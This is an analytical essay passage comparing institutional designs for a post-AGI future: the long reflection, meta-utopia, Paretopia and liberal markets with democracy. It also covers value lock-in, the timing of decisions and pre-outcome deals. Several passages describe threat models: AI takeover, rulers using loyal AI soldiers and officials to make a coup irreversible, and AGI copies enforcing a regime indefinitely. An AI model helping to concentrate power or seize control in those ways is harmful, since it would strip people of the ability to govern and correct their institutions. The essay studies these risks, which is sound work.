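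The Cosmos Institute objects to deriving the best future from a theory. It draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought that people can't tell in advance which way of life will suit them and find out through "experiments in living". Artisans, traders and families each know things that nobody could gather into one calculation. The institute therefore values variety as a means of discovery, not for its own sake. It also argues that the saturation view's map of experiences has no independent support, and MacAskill concedes that he chose much of its structure because it gives attractive results.

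The criticism is aimed at the saturation view, which viatopia doesn't depend on. Mill would also have approved of keeping options open and encouraging debate. The institute accepts that some futures are much better than others. But its argument does count against any precise use of the 50% threshold, because an assessor would have to value ways of life that nobody has tried yet.

The steering conditions also have a gap. They describe moral progress mainly as reflection and argument, whereas Mill thought people also learn by living differently and seeing how it turns out. A society could hold excellent debates and still give people little room to try new ways of living. MacAskill could add this freedom to the list, but a list written in advance will always leave out whatever people have yet to learn, so the people living under it need to be able to change it.

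## Comparing institutions that could carry such a society

Someone has to create and maintain the conditions MacAskill lists. He told 80,000 Hours that any candidate for viatopia raises four questions: how widely power is spread, from one actor controlling everything to a global democracy or something even more dispersed; which beings hold it; when the largest decisions happen; and how people make them, for example by voting or by auction. He puts more weight on the questions than on his own answers, which he says change a lot.

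MacAskill's January essay mentions three designs. In the long reflection, humanity makes itself safe and works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. In a meta-utopia, many communities follow different ideals and people can move between them. In a Paretopia, new abundance gives almost everyone so much that they gain more by cooperating than by fighting. A fourth design keeps the markets and democracy that rich countries already have. *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper by Goldstein and Salib, defends these institutions as the best way to govern the far future, including a civilisation spread across many star systems.

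| Design | How widely power is spread | Who holds it | When the largest decisions happen | How people make them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Widely, though someone must be able to stop people who act early | Humans, perhaps enhanced, with AI advisers | After the reflection | Debate, then agreement or compromise |
| Meta-utopia | Among many communities, with a guardian of the right to leave | Anyone able to move | At different times in different places | Each community decides for itself, and people choose between communities |
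| Paretopia | Among today's powers, perhaps unequally | States, companies and people who exist now | Early, before the abundance arrives | Bargaining |
| Markets under democratic government | Widely, through votes and property | Humans, and perhaps AI systems with goals of their own | Continuously, with chances to reverse them | Prices, elections and legislation |

### The long reflection

*What is existential security?* sets out, in Ord's own words, his three-phase strategy for humanity. People first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. They then reflect, and only afterwards try to achieve humanity's potential. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early descriptions of the second phase. In 2018 he imagined 10 billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, with far greater intelligence than ours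 and almost no attempt to settle the stars. If civilisation lasts a billion years, those 10,000 years are the same share of its history as seven hours of an 80-year life.

MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that good moral arguments are one weak force among many that shape what people believe. He therefore wants to put reflection first, to give these arguments time to work before anyone takes a drastic step. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, worried that if our present values are partly good luck, we might lose them over a thousand years of further change. Any society that stays open to new ideas runs this risk.

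The best-known objection is that preparing for the long reflection may require momentous decisions that the reflection is supposed to examine first. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, points out that people might need a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, to eliminate the risk of nuclear war. Creating either would be such a decision, and so would making people more intelligent so that they can reflect better.

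Stocker also doubts that anyone could keep the reflection going. About 500 generations would have to give up benefits for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Whoever broke the pause first might gain a galaxy. Once everyone knows that somebody will probably break it, waiting becomes pointless and others have more reason to go first. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent people from breaking the pause.

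The economist Robin Hanson made a broader objection in a 2021 Overcoming Bias post, *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argued that small local choices often add up, within a few decades, to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a few specific disasters, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. People would also get used to a static world of debate and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

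A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replied that Hanson has different values, because he doesn't especially want the future to be good by present human standards. This may explain why the benefits of reflection don't persuade him, but it doesn't answer his point about enforcement. Ord's position answers it better. He guesses that the world could become secure with the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Hanson also accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. A government that delayed only the settlement of other star systems would leave most of ordinary life alone.

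Reflection might also be short. Stocker cites an estimate that all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. Such a machine could match all of that thinking in a millionth of a second. But people would have to survive long enough to build it, and more thinking might not produce one answer. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some good ways of life exclude each other. No city, for instance, could have fully offered both the political participation of Athenian citizens and Sparta's discipline under kings. MacAskill allowed for this in 2018, suggesting that society might devote different parts of the universe to different values.

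The design also offers people with suffering-focused views the least protection when they need it most. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, observes that if careful and compassionate thinkers control the future, they will already have averted most of the terrible outcomes. The greater danger is that things go wrong before they take control. *The Long (Self-)Correction* adds that humans may first need to correct their own flaws, including overconfidence about philosophy and strategy, and may fail.

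### Many communities and a right to leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a meta-utopia in which communities pursue different visions of the good life. People can leave any community, and nobody can impose a vision on the others. The blogger Scott Alexander proposed something similar in Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* explains how his imaginary archipelago stays free. A global body called UniGov can override any of the small nations, but only within a narrow mandate. UniGov's core task is to protect the right to leave, since without that right a community could enslave its members.

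MacAskill's version is the "morally exploratory world" of his 2022 book. He expects the best societies to win out over time because people are free to choose among them. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he wants free speech, "fairly free migration" and perhaps charter cities, which have their own laws inside a larger country. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes his view that if some values are going to lock in, they should be open-minded and exploratory ones. This design leaves more room for Mill's experiments in living than the long reflection does, because people can try ideas as well as debate them.

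But people don't always move to the morally best society. They may move for higher pay or to join friends. Suppose one community mistreats millions of digital workers and uses the profits to give every human resident a large income, while its neighbour treats digital minds well and is poorer. Many humans may move to the first, and the workers can't leave. Children and animals can't leave on their own either. For competition to improve how societies treat those who can't leave, the guardian would have to do more than keep the borders open.

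Large communities also have advantages unrelated to their values. Constantin (2014), in *Exit Voice and Empire*, argues that when one group is dominant and successful, a dissatisfied member usually does better by trying to change it than by starting again. Empires gave their subjects common roads, laws and measurements that a small breakaway group would lack. For example, suppose someone rates a big city 4 for its values and 6 for the benefits of its size, and a new settlement 9 for its values and 0 for its size. They will stay in the city, because its total is 10 and the settlement's is 9. If enough like-minded people moved together to raise the settlement's size score to 3, its total would be 12 for each of them, but nobody wants to move first, while the total is still 9.

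Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) criticizes MacAskill's experimentalism for containing little politics. The only political experiment his book praises is Deng Xiaoping's charter cities in China, and the book omits the Tiananmen Square massacre. This matters for institutional design because the central government that permitted those cities could also crush movements it disliked. A world of free communities needs an authority strong enough to enforce the right to leave and to stop one community from attacking another, but too weak or constrained to do much else.

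### Paretopia and the arithmetic of abundance

Eric Drexler's Paretopia is named after the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In the London talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. A 2024 article with the same title examines the incentives. At the usual growth rate of about 3.5% a year, a thousandfold increase would take about 200 years, but advanced AI might bring it soon enough for today's leaders to plan around it.

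The argument depends on people gaining less from each extra unit of wealth as they get richer. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of wealth is worth the same. Suppose two rivals each own half of everything and can agree to split a larger total equally. Either could instead try to take 90% of the larger total, but if the attempt fails, the growth never happens and both keep only what they have now. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below the figure in the table.

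| Growth in total resources | If every doubling is worth the same | If every extra unit is worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 59% | 71% |
| 1,000 times | 8% | 44% |

With a thousandfold increase, an equal split would raise each rival's position by 6.9 on the logarithmic scale, while taking 90% would raise it by 7.5. Hardly anyone should risk losing the 6.9 to gain another 0.6. The case for sharing would be even stronger if a failed attempt to take 90% meant war and left the rivals poorer than before.

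The right-hand column shows who might not be persuaded. Someone who wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with a particular kind of life gets the same value from every extra galaxy, and would accept a 40% chance of failure. Drexler also concedes that a desire for power over others remains a problem, since growth cannot give two people control of each other. People who care about status may resent a neighbour's greater wealth, even though all of them could live very well. A country that fears attack may want superiority however rich it is. Drexler thinks defence can be secure even between unequal powers, but says the subject needs more study.

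Paretopia therefore describes a motive for a bargain more than a set of institutions. It also sets a low standard, because a future can improve on the present for everyone now alive and still fall far short of a near-best one. Digital minds that don't yet exist have no part in the bargain. Paretopia's most practical lesson is that leaders have to understand how much there is to share before they start fighting over it.

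### Markets governed by democracies

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, think that longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) have neglected institutions. They compare longtermists with Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in early industrial society and predicted a crisis. Wages rose instead, because markets created new kinds of work and democracies built welfare states. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted that jobs like coal mining would give way to jobs like ultrasound technician. In *Liberalism Forever*, a Forethought podcast episode about the paper, they say their null hypothesis is that today's institutions already hold most of the answers.

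They take each standard argument for markets or democracy, identify its assumptions, and ask whether those assumptions would still hold under advanced AI, explosive growth and space settlement.

#### What markets would still do

Markets gather knowledge that is spread among millions of people. A powerful AI might combine existing data better than any Soviet planner could, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that it would have the right data. Much of what people know about their own wants is tacit, and some of it may not exist until they have to choose at a real price. This is a good argument against planning by questionnaire, but it is less convincing if AI systems can predict someone's choices from years of observation, a possibility Goldstein and Salib discuss in the podcast.

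Markets also tend to move goods to those who will pay most for them, but they sometimes fail. AI could reduce one source of failure by making it cheap to check quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts. Two parties who can bargain at low cost can also settle disputes over pollution. Longer lives might reduce another source of failure, neglect of the distant future, because people who expect to live for millennia have selfish reasons to care about it. Population growth would help with science, because a discovery costs the same however many people use it.

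Concentrated ownership is the hardest case. MacAskill worries that whichever country or company first grabs resources in space will keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, and those who hoard it encourage others to invent substitutes. A democracy can also break up a monopoly, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib therefore prefer clear, medium-sized property rights in space to common ownership or equal shares, even if those rights go to whoever arrives first.

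The comparison with Standard Oil holds only if rivals can enter the market and a government can overrule the owner. A November 2026 podcast from Forethought gives reasons to doubt both. The guests, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, discuss how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, lasers or strikes on launch sites. The guests also ask whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence, and Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but not use it. Standard Oil could not use weapons to keep competitors out. A property system for space would need a way to keep entry open before it could rely on trade to disperse an early lead.

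Goldstein and Salib also challenge the claim that two factions have nothing to exchange if each wants as many resources as possible. One could specialise in propulsion and the other in computing. Both would gain by avoiding delay, because the expansion of the universe puts more of it out of reach every year. This enlarges the total, but a group with good values and 1% of the resources would still have only 1% of that total, so it doesn't help a small minority in the way moral trade does.

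#### What democracy would still do

One familiar argument for democracy is that a majority vote pools many people's judgements. This argument becomes weaker once AI makes individual predictions very accurate, because pooling them then adds little. Goldstein and Salib rely more on arguments about incentives.

One argument comes from selectorate theory, which explains policy by how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Suppose that a country of a million people has a budget of a million units. The leader can spend it all on something that everyone shares, worth 3 units to each person, or divide it among supporters. An autocrat who needs only 1,000 supporters will divide it, because each of them then gets 1,000 units. A president who needs 500,001 could give each of them slightly less than 2 units, so spending on the shared good is a better way to win votes. The size of the economy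 does not affect this reasoning.

Democracy also makes promises believable. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich may offer to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to withdraw the offer once the danger has passed. Giving everyone the vote makes the promise believable because the vote is hard to take back. Elections also let people remove a bad government without having to know which policies are best, which becomes more useful as the future becomes harder to predict. Deliberation lets groups with different values, perhaps including humans and AI systems, reach compromises.

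Goldstein and Salib note that the lock-in scenarios that worry longtermists involve a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and elections and the separation of powers are meant to prevent one. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that lock-in of values would matter much, because markets serve selfish people too. But they define welfare as getting what one prefers, and admit that lock-in would be more worrying if pleasure, friendship or some other good matters regardless of what people prefer. This is a large concession to MacAskill, who is trying to allow for those moral views.

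Another worry is that people will slowly lose influence once AI does most of the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to listen to its citizens, as in some oil states. Goldstein and Salib answer that the classic oil state owns the oil, whereas citizens would own the AI and could refuse to pay taxes. Even if one company owned all the AI, voters could tax or seize its profits. Norway has remained responsive to voters despite its oil.

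This answer assumes that elections still decide who governs. In the podcast, Goldstein and Salib discuss how AI could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers would not need human supporters. In the example above, a ruler who needs nobody can keep the whole million. The theory that explains why democracies provide public goods therefore also explains why an AI-backed coup would be hard to reverse. A defence of liberalism has to include a way to stop governments from replacing everyone who might refuse an order.

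If each AI had one vote, whoever bought the most computing power could decide an election, because people could copy AI systems cheaply and tune their opinions. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to systems that merely carry out their owners' wishes. For AI systems with their own goals, a constitution could cap their combined share of the vote, limit how fast they reproduce, or require new ones to have varied opinions or basic liberal values.

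### What the welfare theorems guarantee

In an exchange under MacAskill's January essay, a commenter called Simon suggested that markets may be the best route to viatopia. He argued from two theorems of welfare economics that markets without failures maximise social welfare. On this view, if governments prevent monopoly in superintelligence and tax activities that harm others, a good future will emerge without anyone having to define it.

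Toby Ord pointed out that markets can be efficient while 8 billion people are in misery. He was replying to the common view that the welfare theorems show that markets maximise welfare. The first theorem guarantees only Pareto efficiency, which means nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose one person has nine loaves, another has one, and both want only bread. They have nothing to trade, so the result is efficient even if the second person is starving. Ord allowed that his extreme case might not arise if trade left everyone at least as well off as now. But a world with today's billions in poverty would satisfy the theorem.

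Under the second theorem, a market can reach any efficient result if the government first redistributes wealth suitably. Moving four loaves gives each person five, which is also efficient. Ord argued that reaching the desired result depends mostly on the transfer, which may have to be radical. Simon agreed that he had said too little about redistribution. He still thought that markets, taxes and transfers were a better place to start than entirely new institutions.

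Goldstein and Salib state the theorems correctly and give taxes and transfers a central role, but two gaps remain. First, the transfer in the theorem is a lump sum that nobody can change by working or investing less, whereas real taxes usually alter behaviour. Second, efficiency is judged only by the preferences that count in the market. Neither a chicken nor a digital mind that owns nothing can bid for better treatment, so a market could be fully efficient by this standard while people treat both terribly.

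### The charge of faint-hearted liberalism

Goldstein and Salib call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because both sound liberal in the abstract but could require illiberal measures in practice. They fear that viatopia's threshold could justify a seizure of power. In their example, a small group with good morals could try to end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The attempt has a 20% chance of success, and success would produce a society worth 50% of the best feasible outcome. A liberal society is certain to achieve 45%. The coup's expected value is only 10%, but it offers the only chance of a society that formally counts as a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which strategy follows from MacAskill's theory, or whether the answer would change if the liberal society were worth only 15%.

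MacAskill can answer the numerical example. His definition measures a society's prospects, and a society about to attempt this coup has an expected value of 10, assuming that failure is worth nothing. The liberal society does better whether its expected value is 45 or 15. To beat it, the coup would need a better than 90% chance of success in the first case and better than 30% in the second. The example does refute the view that crossing the 50% line is the goal, which is a further reason to compare policies by expected value.

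That answer still leaves both sides open to illiberal conclusions. Goldstein and Salib also want whichever institutions produce the most value. If a coup had a 60% chance of producing a society worth 100, then by their own principle they should prefer it to a society certain to be worth 45. They rely on evidence that liberal institutions do better on average, and MacAskill relies on similar evidence about what dictators are like. He also lets people count a seizure of power against the whole history that follows it, as someone who believes in a right to democratic government would.

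The fears about the long reflection are more specific. An economy that grows by 3% a year will be more than 360 times larger in 200 years. If the reflection has to come before such changes, someone has to block even modest growth, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement. If it goes on alongside growth, Goldstein and Salib ask what is new about it, since liberal societies have debated their values for centuries. If a superintelligent AI does the reflecting in an hour, either the authorities force people to obey its verdict or the AI has to persuade them like anyone else, and may fail.

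MacAskill has a good reply to the last fear. In one of the 2018 interviews that MichaelA collects, he called it "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted AI systems to supply arguments, and perhaps new experiences, while people kept the final judgement, at least until people had gradually and deliberately handed over more of it. Goldstein and Salib call a similar option liberal. They go further in one respect, because on the podcast they prefer giving votes to AI systems with their own values over deferring to AI wholesale.

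The fear about bans is harder to dismiss, because a reflection in which nobody moves to the stars for tens of thousands of years needs someone to stop those who try. MacAskill no longer says that viatopia must last long, and a short delay to one kind of project would interfere far less with people's lives. But even a short delay would take force if somebody refused to wait. Anyone who proposes one should say who may stop whom, for how long, and where those who are stopped can appeal.

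Goldstein and Salib's view has this problem too. They say that liberal institutions may need radical updating, and their proposals for AI voters would let a constitution set how many minds may exist and which values their makers must install. If those minds have interests, such control is more intrusive than a ban on launching rockets. Their disagreement with MacAskill is smaller than the label "faint-hearted" suggests, since they credit him with many liberal proposals, such as guarding against AI-enabled coups, and allow that long-term liberalism may be one version of viatopia.

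Goldstein and Salib disagree with MacAskill about what to do if liberalism turns out to achieve little. They would be content with 10% of what is physically possible if no other institutions could do better. MacAskill could also accept judging liberalism against the alternatives, but he treats a low score as a reason to look for improvements, including ones that people in a free and prosperous society aren't asking for.

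### Few hands or many

All four designs spread power to some extent. One argument against doing so concerns weapons. Suppose that 100 actors can each cause a global catastrophe, and that each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any year. If the chances are independent, the world has a 37% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. With a single actor, it has a 99% chance. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that under such conditions, wanting very few actors, or even one, is "not an insane view".

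But safety is only one of the two factors in MacAskill's estimate. With these figures, spreading power still scores higher if survivors can expect a future more than about 2.7 times as good as under a single ruler (99 divided by 37). For example, if Flourishing is 10% with power spread widely and 2% under one ruler, the scores are 3.7 and about 2. If Flourishing under one ruler is 5% instead, the single ruler scores higher.

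MacAskill gives several reasons to expect a single ruler to do badly. The ruler would probably have the wrong moral view, as almost anyone would. People who win total power are also worse than a random choice, because the struggle for it favours ruthlessness, and he cites Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples. Once in power, they have less reason to reflect, since nobody around them can safely disagree. In Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer's *New Podcast Release Will MacAskill*, he said that intense concentration of power was the danger that worried him most at the time.

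If most people have the wrong values, that doesn't by itself favour spreading power. Suppose that one person in ten has good values, that only their projects are worth anything, and that value is proportional to resources. A ruler chosen at random gives a 10% chance of a future worth 100, for an average of 10. Equal shares for everyone put 10% of resources to good use, which is also worth 10. Wide distribution is better if rulers are worse than average, if living among equals improves people's values, or if the good minority can trade for much more than its original share. It is worse if the majority can extort resources from that minority, and MacAskill says extortion is his biggest worry about this whole approach.

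Goldstein and Salib argue instead that if the spread of cheap weapons lets ordinary citizens threaten the state, its leaders have more reason to share wealth and to make their promise to share it credible through democracy. This could protect against organised groups whose demands a government can meet, but not against someone who wants to kill as many people as possible or a laboratory that causes a disaster by accident.

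Society can also concentrate some kinds of power while spreading others. An international body could have the right to inspect dangerous laboratories and shut them down, but no say over taxes, religion or how people live. Ord's minimal constraints and Scott Alexander's UniGov both follow this pattern, and multinational AI projects might apply it to superintelligence. But a body able to stop every other actor from building a decisive weapon may be able to build one itself. Dividing its command among several states would make that harder, but would also slow it down in an emergency. This trade-off becomes easier when the body needs less force, so cheap defences such as vaccines and secure software weaken the case for putting anyone in charge of everyone else.

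## Deciding what to settle early and what to leave open

The same institutions can make a decision early or late. Two democracies with identical constitutions might choose different times to divide up other star systems, one in 2040 and the other in 2140, and even a dictator might leave the largest questions to later generations. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that there are arguments both for making some very big decisions early and for delaying them as long as possible.

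The usual argument for waiting is that later people may know more. Economists call the benefit option value, which is how much better it is to keep the choice open than to make the best choice available now. Suppose a society must choose between two uses of distant galaxies, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and people today have a 60% chance of choosing correctly. Deciding now has an expected value of 60. If later people would have a 90% chance, waiting has an expected value of 90, so the option value is 30.

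That assumes later people act on what they learn and nobody takes the choice away from them. If somebody might seize the galaxies first, leaving a future worth 10, waiting is better only if the chance of a seizure is below 37.5%. If later people would choose correctly only 70% of the time, because many of them know what is best but don't care, that threshold falls to about 17%. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that people can't always leave problems to future AI systems, since wiser advisers can't help against a coup that has already succeeded.

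### Whether choices made this century could last

Timing matters much less if nothing people decide now will last. A common objection is that the effects of almost any action "wash out" over very long periods, with extinction the one great exception. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill begins his reply by arguing that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. He thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle our region of space at around 50%. Preventing extinction therefore mainly changes who lives here. If the replacements would be as good as us on average, preventing it is worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears.

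AI systems that replaced us would probably build a civilisation of their own, so people who want to prevent an AI takeover already accept that some events affect the quality of civilisation for a very long time. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgement about AI takeover but refuse to make any about, for example, which country comes to dominate the world.

He takes his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if people were notably uncertain before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less uncertain afterwards. A society can therefore keep changing after a lock-in, even though most of the long-run outcomes it might have reached are no longer possible.

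Past rulers had limited control over the future because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, and their institutions drifted. MacAskill thinks AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work people can) could remove each of these limits. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in many places. As working copies learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check that the copies still had the same goals. Rulers could also live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo with copies of himself. If parents and companies can choose the values of the beings they create, a regime may not need to watch its citizens, because they will sincerely approve of it. People might also edit their own minds to make their faith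 or party loyalty unshakeable.

Fewer shocks would disturb such a regime. Once people have invented nearly everything they can, no new invention will upset the balance of power. A single world power would have no rivals. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever first owns them might keep them for good.

A government doesn't need all this technology at the start. Suppose it can hold power for 10 years, and uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then uses those 20 to make itself secure for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". With a constant 10% chance of falling in each period, the government will fall sooner or later. If the chance halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling.

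MacAskill isn't confident that any of these events will happen. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of the argument, from MacAskill's 2022 book, in his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He points out that cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it "rots" as the systems around it change. Hanson also finds a world of competing immortals easy to imagine, and doubts that one AI will suddenly leap ahead of everyone else. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a billion years might then meet alien rivals.

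Reloading an original AGI is a fair answer to the point about rot, since no city can consult its founders. MacAskill compares it to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But within four years of writing it, the two men disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. Even a perfect copy of the original AGI would have to apply old words to things nobody had imagined when they were written, so a regime could drift without changing its text.

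Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that MacAskill treats technology as the deciding factor in whether values lock in, and neglects the institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. This objection applies less to the 2025 essay, because most of its lock-in mechanisms require someone to hold unchecked power, which institutions can prevent.

Even if a choice lasts, people may not be able to tell whether it will do good or harm. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds his arguments "surprisingly robust", but notes that some events could fix much of the future in directions nobody can predict. Preventing such events may be worthwhile for anyone who expects the future to be good on the whole. This is a reason to postpone irreversible choices even if nobody knows which option is best.

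### Making an open society hard to overturn

In his January essay, MacAskill calls for both a wide variety of possible futures and structures that nobody can easily overturn. Rob Wiblin argued in the interview that if people can easily make things permanent, a society can protect its open procedures, but a faction can just as easily protect its favourite outcome. If that is hard, he said, outcomes stay open, but people could also abolish the procedures. MacAskill agreed that there was a tension. In his 2022 book he had called it the "lock-in paradox", meaning that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

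His model for handling it is the US Constitutional Convention, whose delegates set procedures for making laws and for amending those procedures, but left most of the laws to later Americans. But the example also shows how hard it is to fix a procedure without fixing outcomes. The delegates barred Congress from ending the import of enslaved people before 1808, and barred anyone from amending that clause before then. Americans abolished slavery by amendment only after a civil war. Amendments also need the approval of three-quarters of the states, so 13 of today's 50 can block any amendment. Because the formal rules are so rigid, Americans have also relied on reinterpretation, protest and war to bring about change. An AGI that enforced a constitution to the letter would remove those other routes, so the amendment rule would have to be much better than the one the founders wrote.

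MacAskill uses the term "lock-out" for a commitment that deliberately keeps later choices open. He suggests that nobody should settle other star systems before 2100. People who wait can still leave in 2101. If some leave early, they may reach the best places first, and nobody who leaves later will overtake them. The question could become urgent soon after superintelligence arrives. Forethought estimates that the Sun gives out enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. A reader of Forethought's newsletter likewise proposed blocking the most irreversible acts first, such as launching self-copying probes.

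Hanson thinks the danger lies in enforcing the ban, because any central power strong enough to protect reflection or limit competition between nations might itself cause the lock-in it was created to prevent. MacAskill's own account of escape velocity supports Hanson's concern, since a body that is secure until 2100 could use that time to become secure until 2200. A fixed end date helps only if the enforcers have no say in extending it. It would be safer for the ban to lapse unless a large majority of countries, voting separately, renewed it.

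The date of a convention is also a choice. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a global convention that would begin once a panel of experts confirms that AI has passed a defined threshold. If the delegates met too early, they would lack good AI help with their deliberations, but if they waited too long, a catastrophe might already have happened. In the meantime, they could prepare without committing anyone. *Carving up the future* predicts that people will write the decisive treaties and charters in haste and confusion, and recommends publishing "seed documents" now so that negotiators could borrow their wording.

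### Deals that are possible only before the result is known

People can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026) applies the same reasoning to the arrival of advanced AI. If everyone waits until they know who has won, deals that would have improved everybody's prospects become impossible. The paper discusses uncertainty about who will get the larger share of future resources, how large the total will be, and which moral or theoretical views will prove correct.

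#### Who gets the larger share

In one example, two powers compete for all resources, and exactly one will win. Each values resources by their square root, so four times as much is only twice as good. A probability p of winning everything therefore has an expected value of p, the same as a guaranteed share of p². At even odds, each power would accept a quarter of the resources, which leaves half to share out. If the odds are 90 to 10, the stronger power needs 81% and the weaker only 1%, which leaves 18%.

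The right-hand column comes from a Forethought example in which every tenfold increase in resources adds the same value, the winner gets 10,000 units, and the loser keeps one.

| Odds | Stronger power needs | Weaker power needs | Left to share | Left to share in Forethought's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 98% |
| 90 to 10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 60% |
| 99 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 9% |

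If the two powers value resources linearly, nothing is left to share, whatever their odds of winning, because each needs a share equal to its chance of winning and those chances add up to one. Something would be left if the contest itself were destructive. If fighting ruined a fifth of everything, the two powers would together accept 0.8 of the total, leaving 0.2.

Delay tends to shrink the gains the two powers can share by signing an agreement. Suppose the odds are even today and next year's news will move them to 90 to 10 in favour of one side or the other. If the powers wait, the gains fall from 0.50 to 0.18, whichever side is ahead. Forethought shows that in its model the expected gains never grow with time, whatever the starting odds. A leading power may still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker one can offer it a larger share of the gains to sign now.

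The model assumes that both sides agree on the odds. In the square-root example, if each power believed it had a 75% chance of winning, each would demand at least 0.56 of the total, and no division could satisfy both. Governments in an arms race often overrate themselves, so a trusted estimate of who is ahead might help them reach a deal as much as a good draft treaty would.

Enforcement is the harder problem. Once one power is sure that it can take everything, it gains by breaking its promise, and sanctions no longer deter it. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that stronger parties have often broken their earlier agreements throughout history. Forethought suggests that the powers could grow at the same pace and inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under nuclear arms treaties, so that no single betrayal would be decisive.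 They could also hand enforcement to AI systems that would punish a violation even when doing so harmed their owner, or jointly build a separate force to police the deal.

A shorter agreement would require less trust. The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because they didn't know what Antarctica's resources were worth. But two powers that expect to renegotiate in 20 years may spend those years racing for a stronger position. Forethought is unsure whether a deal this large is possible, but is more hopeful than not.

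Its case for trying goes beyond the interests of the two powers. If both survive with a share of the future, people can compare two systems, and groups with different values can trade. An early commitment about who owns what could therefore keep more futures open than waiting would.

#### How large the total will be, and what is valuable

Private individuals could make deals that depend on how large the total turns out to be. In one of Forethought's examples, two people will each own either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. One of them cares only about the average. The other is more cautious and cares about proportional gains and losses, so values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 31.6 units. The cautious person agrees to hand over 30 units if the total is large and receive 8 if it is small. This deal raises the gamble's value to the cautious person to 35.5 units and the other person's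 average from 55 to 66.

The terms of a deal can also depend on which moral view is correct. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the total view of value is correct, and that a buyer thinks resources would then do 100 times as much good. Without a deal, the buyer and a seller will each own 50 units whichever view is correct. The seller, who doesn't care which view is correct, promises the buyer all 50 units if the total view is correct, in return for 6 units if it isn't. The buyer's expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and the seller's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4. By trading with many sellers, the buyer could multiply the original expected impact by at most about ten, however high the stakes, because at fair odds each unit given up if the total view is wrong buys only nine if it is correct.

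The deal requires someone to judge which moral view is correct. Forethought proposes that the parties choose an AI model from a developer they both trust, agree on the question in advance, and cancel the deal if the model reaches no conclusion. Wei Dai's doubts about judging moral arguments apply fully here. If the model has a hidden bias, the deal will reward whoever guessed the bias, even if their moral view is wrong.

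#### Guardrails

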